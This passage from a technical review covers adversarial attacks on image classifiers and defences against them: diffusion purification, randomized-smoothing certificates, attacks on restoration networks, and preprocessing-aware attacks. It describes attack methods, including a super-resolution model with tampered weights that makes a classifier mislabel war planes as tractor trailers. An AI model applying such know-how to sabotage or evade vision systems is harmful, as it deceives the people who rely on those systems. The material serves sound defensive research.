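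NADD's speed is a clearer advantage. It took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for the previous best purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times.

### Keeping the low frequencies

FreqPure splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Pei and colleagues compared attacked images with their clean originals and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase tends to grow with frequency. They conclude that a purifier should keep the low frequencies of the input and rebuild the rest.

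At every reverse step, the method estimates the finished image. It replaces the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with those of the input and keeps its low-frequency phases within a fixed range of the input's. It lets the phases vary within this range because attacks affect them at all frequencies. In a test with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, these two changes together raised robust accuracy from 71.7% to 77.4%.

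An attacker who knows that this design preserves low frequencies can put the perturbation there. The low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues already defeats DiffPure, even though DiffPure doesn't deliberately preserve low frequencies. Guided purifiers, which also stay close to the attacked input, did worse than DiffPure against attacks that used exact gradients. Pei and colleagues computed gradients through a shortened purifier and acknowledge that fast, accurate gradients are still hard to compute.

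Their ImageNet comparison also shows how much a baseline's robust accuracy depends on its settings. DiffPure had 40.6% robust accuracy at a purification depth of 0.2, 48.2% at 0.3 and 41.7% at 0.4. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. Some of a new method's lead over DiffPure may therefore come from comparing it with a badly tuned version.

### Searching for a cleaner image

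TARO starts from the input image and changes it gradually. For CIFAR-10, it repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the current image and denoise it, which gives a fine estimate u_f.
2. Add more noise to the same image and denoise it, which gives a coarse estimate u_c.
3. Combine the estimates into a target, with γ = 1.4 in the main tests:

$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

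4. Move the current image a little towards the target.

The coarse estimate contains less of the perturbation but also less detail. When γ is above 1, the target goes beyond the fine estimate, and this can cancel errors that the two estimates share. For example, if the coarse estimate makes a pixel 10 levels too dark and the fine one makes it 3 levels too dark, the target at γ = 1.4 is only 0.2 levels too dark. But random errors grow with γ. Robust accuracy was 87.0% at γ = 1.5 and 55.8% at γ = 3.

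An attacker has to differentiate through this search. If the purifier lowers a loss L_p in steps of size η, each step contributes the factor

$$\frac{\partial x_{i+1}}{\partial x_i} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L_p(x_i)$$

As with guided purifiers, an attack that leaves out the second derivative follows the wrong gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas found this fault in the evaluation of CLIPure, an earlier purifier that also works by optimisation. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0% when the attack included the missing derivatives.

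TARO's main test used a one-step approximation of the gradient and combined 20 purifications for each decision. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack with full gradients on 128 images. TARO-2 kept 71.1% accuracy, slightly less than the 74.2% of Score-Opt-O, an older method that uses one noise level at a time. This gives little support to the idea that several noise levels make the purifier more robust. TARO-2-AA reached 87.5%, but AAOpt, their earlier method with the same kind of perturbation network, had already reached 85.5%, a difference of fewer than three images. The perturbation network seems to contribute much more than the extra noise level, and it has to be trained on examples of attacks.

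TARO-2-AA also had 90.1% accuracy under the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, while DiffPure and one-step denoising, which used the same kind of diffusion model, fell to 0%. This test used 64 images in each of three trials. The attack lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy by only a few points, which could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack wasn't working properly. Wesego and Rooshenas describe using full gradients through the search in the AutoAttack test, but not in this one. TARO-2-AA also had 94.7% accuracy on perturbations computed against DiffPure, but that is only a transfer attack.

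On five types of common corruption from CIFAR-10-C, which involve no attacker, TARO-2 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1%. The gain was again largest on Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0%, but accuracy on brightness changes fell from 93.8% to 91.3%.

### What outside tests found

The scores in the first table all come from the designers of each method. Tests by other researchers can give very different results, as with CLIPure. Li, Sun and colleagues tested a score-optimisation purifier that they call ScoreOpt, using 200-step PGD with full gradients, and measured 13.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas list 81% at the same perturbation size under BPDA for Score-Opt-O, which appears to be the same method or a close relative, although the two papers may have used different versions or settings. TARO belongs to the same family, so it would be useful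 to run the 200-step PGD attack on it with full gradients.

Wesego and Rooshenas report 70.5% robust accuracy for ADBM under BPDA, below DiffPure's 81.4%. BPDA is a weak attack against diffusion purifiers, so this result neither contradicts nor confirms ADBM's lead under full-gradient attacks.

### Purifying by compression

A learned image compressor can also serve as a purifier. It turns the image into a short code and reconstructs a picture from it, which may leave out some of the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested these compressors against white-box and adaptive attacks and found that those with more realistic reconstructions were harder to attack. The paper argues that staying close to natural images seems to provide real robustness, and that the effect isn't gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients.

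The claim is plausible, but failed attacks can't easily prove it. Compressors usually round the numbers in the compressed representation, so an attacker has to approximate the gradient of at least one step. Yuezhang and Wei also found that similarity to clean images didn't predict robustness in diffusion purifiers, which gives some reason to doubt the claim.

### Comparison with adversarial training

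Adversarial training is still the better-supported choice when the defender knows what kind of attack to expect. Li, Sun and colleagues compared it with purification on CIFAR-10 under three separate limits on the attacker's changes to an image. These capped the change to each colour value (8/255), the sum of the absolute changes (12), or their Euclidean length (1). The adversarially trained classifiers and the purifier, ADBM, were trained only on attacks under the first limit. Results are percentages.

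| Defence | No attack | Each value | Sum | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 88.5 | 64.3 | 12.1 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The 2023 classifier leads ADBM by 23 points on the attack it was trained against, but trails it by 34 to 41 points on the other two attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues used AutoAttack for the trained classifiers and averaged PGD for the purifiers, which is reasonable because AutoAttack is weaker against random defences. Some other papers use AutoAttack for both kinds of defence. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but not under PGD.

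Some unfamiliar attacks defeat purifiers, as DiffPure's collapse under the low-frequency attack shows. A defender who expects attacks limited by Euclidean length can also train the classifier to resist them. One classifier trained this way had 82.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a smaller limit of 0.5. Purification is most attractive when the type of attack is unknown or retraining the classifier isn't practical.

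Adversarial training takes more compute at the start. The 2023 classifier trained on about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, whereas DiffPure can use an existing diffusion model without further training. Once trained, the classifier needs no extra computation per image, while a purifier has to run on every image. On an A100, TARO-2 takes 1.38 seconds to run five search steps on a batch of 128 small images. With 20 steps and 20 purifications per decision, we estimate it would take almost 0.9 seconds per image.

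### A simple filter as a baseline

A learned purifier should at least beat a cheap preprocessor that needs no training, such as Gaussian noise followed by a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x(p)-x(q))^2}{2r^2}\right)x(q)$$

W_p makes the weights add up to 1, s sets how far the averaging reaches, and r sets how similar two pixels must be to influence each other. The filter smooths fine grain but mostly preserves edges, because pixels on opposite sides of an edge differ too much to be averaged together. It needs little arithmetic per pixel, far less than a pass through a diffusion model.

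In the tests of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, DiffPure clearly beat a similar combination of noise and filtering, both with and without an attack, but it needed much more computation. ADBM, NADD, FreqPure and TARO are mainly compared with other learned purifiers and adversarially trained classifiers. Adding a tuned filter to these comparisons, under the same full-gradient attack, would take little extra work and would show how much of each score comes from the diffusion model.

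## Can a denoiser come with a guarantee?

A denoiser can be part of a system with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and outputs the majority label. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that label, apart from a small stated chance of error. On ImageNet, the best results guarantee a correct label for 70% to 75% of images, but only against changes far smaller than the usual test limit of 4/255.

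### Voting over noisy copies

The method is called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when the image x carries random noise e:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+e)=c\big), \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

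Suppose f gives the top label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can then change the output of g:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. A more general version of the theorem also uses the probability of the second most common label.

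The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ moves the centre of this cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies that f labels differently lie on the side the cloud is moving towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, the share of copies that still get the original label is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

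This share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

A neural network's exact label probabilities under noise are unknown, so the system estimates them. It usually picks the most common label among about 100 noisy copies of the image, then counts how often that label appears among 10,000 or 100,000 new ones. A statistical test turns the count into a lower bound p on the label's probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If p is one half or less, the system abstains. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that get the correct label and have a certified radius larger than the given one. A wrong label can also be certified, because the theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same.

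### Adding the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so p is low and the certificate is small or absent. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. This raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to 33% at a radius of 0.5. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%.

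The denoiser has an easier task here than in other purifiers. It only has to remove Gaussian noise that the system added at a known strength, and doesn't have to find the attacker's perturbation.

Salman and colleagues tried training a denoiser to reduce the pixel difference from the clean image, and training it to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second goal led to higher certified accuracy, although the denoised pictures had strange artefacts. It also worked without access to the protected classifier. A denoiser trained with substitute classifiers reached 31% in the ResNet-50 test.

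They also applied the method to commercial image recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. To limit the cost, they used 100 noisy copies per image, at σ = 0.25. We calculate that even if all 100 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 0.38, at the usual failure probability of 0.1%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full contrast, whereas the diffusion model expects an image that has faded by a factor √a_t. Multiplying the noisy image by √a_t solves this, provided that the time step t satisfies

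$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

In this formula, σ is for colour values from −1 to 1. Papers usually give σ and R for values from 0 to 1, where both numbers are half as large. So σ = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes 1 in the formula, which gives a_t = 0.5, at about step 260 of 1,000 in the schedule of Ho and colleagues. Also on the 0 to 1 scale, σ = 0.25 corresponds to about step 145, close to DiffPure's usual depth on ImageNet, and σ = 1 to about step 396.

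The diffusion model runs only once per copy, estimating all the noise and subtracting it, which usually leaves the picture slightly blurred. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers classified these pictures more accurately than the sharper output of the full random reverse process, which tends to add false details. A deterministic process with several steps did better still. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

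### Why a weak denoiser can't break the proof

The theorem holds for any function f, even a random one, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. The guarantee holds even if the denoiser has all the weaknesses that attackers exploit in other purifiers. An attacker who knows every weight can still only shift the centre of the noise distribution, and the proof already covers the worst-case f for such a shift.

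The proof requires the system to add Gaussian noise with the stated σ and to draw it afresh for every copy. An attacker who could predict the random numbers could optimise against those copies. The stages after the noise also must not use the original image. DiffPure meets this last condition, so a large enough vote over its outputs could have a certificate, although a single run has none. Guided purifiers don't meet it because they keep comparing the result with the input.

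Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify one form of guidance in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. They calculate how much each guided step reveals about the input and stop the guidance when the total reaches a fixed limit. At σ = 2, their method gave the correct label with a positive certified radius for 32.0% of 250 ImageNet images, compared with 26.8% for the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues. At σ = 1, it did slightly worse than the one-step method, at 60.4% compared with 62.0%. Both differences are small for a test of this size.

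A poor denoiser lowers p, which shrinks the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 for p = 0.99, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 0.13 for p = 0.6. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on noise of σ = 0.25 to remove noise of σ = 0.5. The classifier recognised 16.2% of the denoised images, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the full range of noise levels. The theorem holds for both models, but few images would get a certificate for the correct label with the first.

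Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show how the denoiser's errors reach the classifier. If ê is the model's estimate of the noise e, here with a standard deviation of 1, the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}\,(e-\hat{e})$$

The error in the estimate is multiplied by σ, so the same error does more damage at higher noise levels. One method prepares the classifier for this by searching for the noise that, after denoising, confuses it most, and then fine-tuning it on the resulting images.

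### How large is the certified radius?

Suppose that a system with σ = 0.5 classifies 10,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, and about 9,090 of them get the label "truck". The lower bound p is then about 0.9, so

$$R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$$

The photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Changing each of them by an amount d gives a perturbation of length d√150,528, or about 388d. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a uniform change of

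$$d = \frac{0.64}{388} \approx 0.00165 \approx \frac{0.42}{255}$$

The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of length 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius. Even brightening the whole photograph by one level out of 255 is a change of length 1.5, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The same radius allows larger changes if they affect fewer values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A radius of 0.64 also allows a larger uniform change on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, that change is 2.9/255, but the usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

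More noise increases the radius only while the classifier can still recognise the denoised images. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, we calculate that even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.2σ. Covering the 4/255 budget on ImageNet would therefore require σ to be at least 1.9. At σ = 2, the best method in the comparison by Shpilevskiy and colleagues certified a correct label for only 32.0% of images, counting any radius above zero. An image would need a p of about 0.999 to cover 4/255, so certified accuracy at that budget would probably be much lower.

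### The best certified accuracies

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The results for each radius come from the noise level that worked best there.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 33 | 14 | 6 | not given | not given |
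| Pretrained diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best, but at 3.0 an earlier method without a denoiser had already reached 23.4%. Part of the gain at small radii probably comes from a better classifier. They used BEiT, a large transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, whereas Salman and colleagues had protected a ResNet-50. In a CIFAR-10 test, changing only the classifier from a WideResNet to a transformer trained on more data raised certified accuracy at 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.0%.

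Hedayatnia and colleagues also used 10,000 copies, but they tested only 100 images. Their 74% has a margin of error of almost nine points from the choice of images alone, so their lead over the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues is weak evidence of an improvement. The improvement at larger radii is more convincing. In their own comparison, fine-tuning the classifier on ordinary denoised images gave 49% at a radius of 1.5, seven points below their method. They left out *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which had already reported 53.0% at that radius by combining a diffusion model with classifiers trained for smoothing. The gain over the best earlier result is therefore about three points.

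On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on denoised images and certified 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 35.5% at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller ResNet-110 and certified 69.6% and 46.6%.

More noise makes a larger radius possible, but it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. BEiT's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

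### What a certificate costs to compute

The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks for each noise level. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate based on 10,000 copies would take about four hours if that is the time for one noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

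A deployed system can skip computing a certificate for each image and return a label from a smaller vote, abstaining when the vote is too close. Certified accuracy on test images estimates how often such a guarantee holds for similar images, but the radius for any particular new image is unknown.

Newer methods reduce the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports that certification becomes nearly ten times faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier whose certified radius has an exact formula with a limit on how quickly a pretrained encoder's output can change. It reports competitive certified accuracy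 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with little extra computation.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes certificates without random sampling, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more copies. We calculate that the extra sampling needed is modest. In the truck example, lowering that chance to one in a million with the same 10,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. Keeping the radius at 0.64 would take a little over twice as many copies.

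### Beyond classification

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-step diffusion denoising on four tasks in *Beyond Classification*. They used DINOv2, a network pretrained to turn images into general-purpose features, and trained a small output network for each task. Their noise levels were step 10 (a standard deviation of about 6 levels out of 255) and step 396 (σ = 1).

Their own attack targets the diffusion stage. At each of 50 steps, it adds noise to the perturbed image, denoises it once, and computes the gradient through the denoiser and the perception model together. The next table shows results for the smallest DINOv2 model under PGD with a budget of 3/255. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the retrieval score is mean average precision. Lower is better only for depth error.

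| Denoising | Attack | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.9 | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| Low noise | None | 95.5 | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
| High noise | None | 80.6 | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| None | PGD without denoiser | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Low noise | PGD without denoiser | 46.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.7 |
| Low noise | PGD through low-noise denoiser | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
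| High noise | PGD without denoiser | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 |
| High noise | PGD through high-noise denoiser | 64.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.6 |

High noise makes results on clean images much worse. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation map was empty. Larger versions of DINOv2 lost about as much performance as the small one, and the largest model's depth error rose by 57%.

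Low noise barely reduces accuracy on clean images, but it protects poorly against attacks. Attacks that include the denoiser reduce classification accuracy to zero. An attack that leaves out the denoiser, but randomly shifts, flips and rescales the image while computing the perturbation, still reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

Of the attacks Belousov and colleagues tried on their high-noise pipeline, those computed through high-noise denoising did the most damage, lowering classification accuracy by 16 points. They nonetheless conclude that these attacks are ineffective and that high noise protects against all the attacks they tried. The attacks used a single random denoising run per step, and averaging gradients over many runs would probably lower accuracy further.

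None of these results has a certificate, because the system denoises each image once and doesn't vote. Voting wouldn't have produced a guarantee at this budget, because a perturbation of 3/255 can have a length of 4.6, and a vote over 10,000 copies could certify at most about 0.07 at the low noise level and 3.2 at the high one. A majority vote over labels wouldn't work for depth estimation, so the system would have to combine its outputs another way, such as by taking a median.

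### Are certificates too small to matter?

Kassis and colleagues leave certified systems out of their tests of diffusion purification. They object that the guarantees cover only small Euclidean perturbations, need thousands of noisy copies per image, and don't cover changes larger than the certified radius that are still invisible to people. The brightness example supports this last point, since a change of one level out of 255 would be very hard to see. Their low-frequency attack exploits the same mismatch between visibility and Euclidean distance.

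Certificates are useful because no later attack can invalidate them. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy fell sharply as attacks improved, but the 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 still holds for the same system and radius, subject to the stated chance of statistical error.

Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack. A perturbation larger than the certified radius may still leave the prediction unchanged, because the theorem assumes the worst possible f and real networks may behave better. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the two limits are far apart, so attacks remain the main source of evidence about robustness.

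## Can the restoration network itself be the target?

A small change to an image can make a restoration network produce a badly damaged picture, even if the attacker doesn't know which perception model will receive it. An attacker can also tamper with the network's weights before anyone uses it. In 2026, researchers altered a super-resolution model so that the classifier receiving its output labelled 80% of war planes as tractor trailers, while the usual measures of image quality hardly changed.

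### Spoiling the restored picture

To attack a restoration network f, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ that changes the output as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The attacker compares the network's output on the perturbed input with its normal output f(x), so the attack needs no correct label, clean original or perception model. The search is the same kind of repeated gradient attack as in earlier sections.

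In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight networks that enlarge images by a factor of four. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on EDSR, a convolutional network, the PSNR between the original and attacked images was 41.37 dB at the input but only 17.05 dB at the output. We calculate that a typical change of about 2.2 levels per colour value grew to about 36, some 16 times larger, whereas a good purifier would have shrunk it.

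Networks trained to produce sharp, realistic texture did worst under attack. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN is trained with a generative adversarial loss. ESRGAN's attacked output had a PSNR of 9.57, compared with 14.59 for RRDB. Bicubic interpolation, which involves no learning, was much more robust than any of the eight networks.

Denoisers need a slightly different test because their inputs are already noisy. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the total noise strength the same and let the attacker choose only part of the noise. They also required the perturbation to average zero, since adding a constant only makes the picture slightly brighter. On grey images with noise of 25 levels, the DnCNN denoiser reached a PSNR of 29.16 when all the noise was random and 23.12 when the attacker controlled a part with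 a strength of 7 levels. The typical error doubled from about 9 levels to about 18, still below the 25 levels of noise in the input.

An attack on a rain-removal network can make its output worse than the rainy input. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked six derainers on street scenes with simulated rain. The rainy pictures had an average PSNR of 19.7, which deraining normally raised to between 30 and 36. Under attack, the derained pictures had a PSNR of between 11 and 13, averaged over perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 intensity levels.

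They also tried an attack that maximises the LPIPS distance between the two outputs. Like the pixel attack, it did not use the segmentation network. It left PSNR at about 20, much higher than the pixel attack did, but segmentation was worse for five of the six derainers. A defender who monitored only PSNR would therefore have misjudged which attack harmed segmentation more.

### Transformers and other newer restorers

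Newer architectures are still vulnerable. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (2023) found severe ringing in attacked images from Restormer, a transformer, and strong grid and colour artefacts in those from NAFNet, a simplified relative. *CosPGD* (2023) reports that under ordinary PGD, NAFNet looked about as robust as a similar network until the attack had run for 20 steps. The paper's own attack exposed NAFNet's weakness after three steps.

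Dai and Jiang (2026), in *RefSR-Adv*, attacked networks that enlarge an image using a second, sharper picture of something similar. They changed only this reference picture, by at most 8 levels, so the main image would still pass a signature check. The table gives the PSNR of the enlarged images on one of their datasets.

| Network | Type | Clean reference | Attacked reference |
|---|---|---|---|
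| TTSR | Transformer | 25.40 | 21.84 |
| MASA | Convolutional | 24.65 | 19.69 |
| DATSR | Transformer | 27.76 | 17.12 |
| SSMTF | Mamba (a state-space model) | 28.13 | 18.88 |

The two transformers lost very different amounts, so we can infer little from the type of network. Dai and Jiang point out that TTSR and MASA shrink the reference before using it, which filters out much of the fine perturbation. DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution to recover more detail, so they also pick up more of the perturbation.

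Some newer networks can enlarge an image by any factor. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that damages the output at every factor. It samples points from the network's continuous description of the image instead of computing the whole enlarged picture, so it doesn't need more computing resources as the factor grows. They say it is hundreds of times faster than the earlier method at 30 times enlargement. They suggest that publishers could use it to protect low-resolution previews from unauthorised enlargement.

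None of these studies attacks a diffusion restorer. Dai and Jiang left out diffusion models because random denoising works differently from a fixed mapping. Attacking a diffusion restorer is probably feasible, since DiffAttack already pushes a diffusion purifier towards bad reconstructions, but the effect on restored images could be larger or smaller than the effects in the table.

### A super-resolution model with altered weights

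An attacker who can change the network itself doesn't need access to any image later. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) consider attacks through a compromised model repository, a malicious contractor who fine-tunes a model, or another weak point in the supply chain. Their method, AdvSR, trains a super-resolution network to produce images that look like the true high-resolution image but make a particular classifier mistake one chosen class for another. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger in the input.

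The attack is meant to hide war planes by making the classifier label them as tractor trailers. The next table shows results for SwinIR, a transformer, in front of a YOLOv11 classifier trained on either 5 or 20 classes.

| SwinIR model | PSNR | SSIM | War planes labelled tractor trailer | War planes mislabelled in any way | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classes, clean | 27.34 | 0.85 | 4% | 4% | 98.0% |
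| 5 classes, altered | 27.59 | 0.85 | 80% | 80% | 98.0% |
| 20 classes, clean | 26.05 | 0.84 | 0% | 10% | 90.3% |
| 20 classes, altered | 20.57 | 0.48 | 26% | 60% | 85.4% |

With five classes, the altered model has a slightly higher PSNR than the clean one. Image-quality checks don't detect the attack because super-resolution is never exact. The clean model's output already differs from the true image by about 11 levels per colour value. We calculate that an extra change of 2 levels, unrelated to this error, would lower PSNR by only about 0.14 dB, while PSNR varies between test images with a standard deviation of more than 5 dB. A change too small to show up in average PSNR can still be in a direction that misleads the classifier.

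With 20 classes, PSNR and SSIM fell sharply, so an ordinary quality check would probably have caught the attack. The 80% figure comes from only 50 images of war planes, one pair of classes and one classifier, which the attacker had used in training. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) say they have since made the attack work with more classes and made it less visible.

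A more direct check is to run labelled images through the complete pipeline and measure accuracy for each class. In the five-class test, accuracy on war planes fell from 96% to 20%, which would be hard to overlook. Average accuracy is less useful when there are many classes. If one of 1,000 equally common classes in a test set fails completely, the average falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

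### Finding altered weights from the output

Reid and colleagues built a detector that uses only the enlarged image. It measures the image's power at each spatial frequency, averages over all directions, and passes the resulting 256 numbers to a classifier based on decision trees. They trained the classifier on the outputs of clean and altered models. The table shows the share of test images for which the detector correctly identified the kind of model that produced them.

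| Model under test | Trained on this architecture only | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 50.0% | 85.6% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |

The detector works well on architectures in its training data. But when trained without SRCNN, an older convolutional network, it labelled every image from the altered SRCNN as clean. It had learned to detect added power at the highest frequencies, which the altered EDSR and SwinIR models produce, whereas the altered SRCNN mostly reduces power there.

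Someone checking a suspect model can combine the detector's results for many images, because the same weights, altered or not, produced all of them. If the errors are fairly independent, 85% accuracy per image is enough for a confident decision. Combining results wouldn't have helped with the unfamiliar SRCNN, because the detector missed every altered image.

Reid and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also trains the network to avoid the detector. This is a realistic possibility, since Duba-Sullivan and colleagues already name controlling the output's frequencies as a way to make AdvSR harder to notice.

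### Resizing and the image the model sees

Even a preprocessing step without learned weights can be attacked. For example, a system might shrink photographs from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each small block, or about one in 21, and discarding the rest. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker changes only the pixels that will be kept, so a person sees almost the original photograph while the classifier receives a different picture. The label may then be wrong for the photograph even if it is correct for the picture the classifier received.

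*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), presents an attack that exploits weaknesses in both the scaling step and the classifier. The attacker can only submit images and read the labels. Most existing defences against image-scaling attacks failed to stop it, and it also worked on a commercial image-analysis service.

### Working out the preprocessing from outside

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) extends this to other kinds of preprocessing. An attacker who sees only labels usually tries many slightly different images to find where the label changes. If the preprocessor turns several of them into the same image, the attacker wastes those queries. An attacker who knows the preprocessor can concentrate on changes that remain after preprocessing.

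The table shows the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. All the results come from versions of the same label-only attack.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
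| Reduced colour depth, 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR used as a denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Resizing seems to make the classifier more than four times as hard to fool, but this advantage disappears when the attacker accounts for the resizing. The learned denoiser keeps some of its apparent benefit, since even an attacker who accounts for it needs a perturbation almost three times as large as without the denoiser. An attacker with access to the denoiser's gradients could do better, so this result doesn't show that the denoiser is secure.

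Sitawarin and colleagues identify an unknown preprocessor by guessing what it is and testing the guess. They first find two almost identical images that receive different labels, so that nearly any change that reaches the classifier would alter at least one label. They then make a change to both images that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

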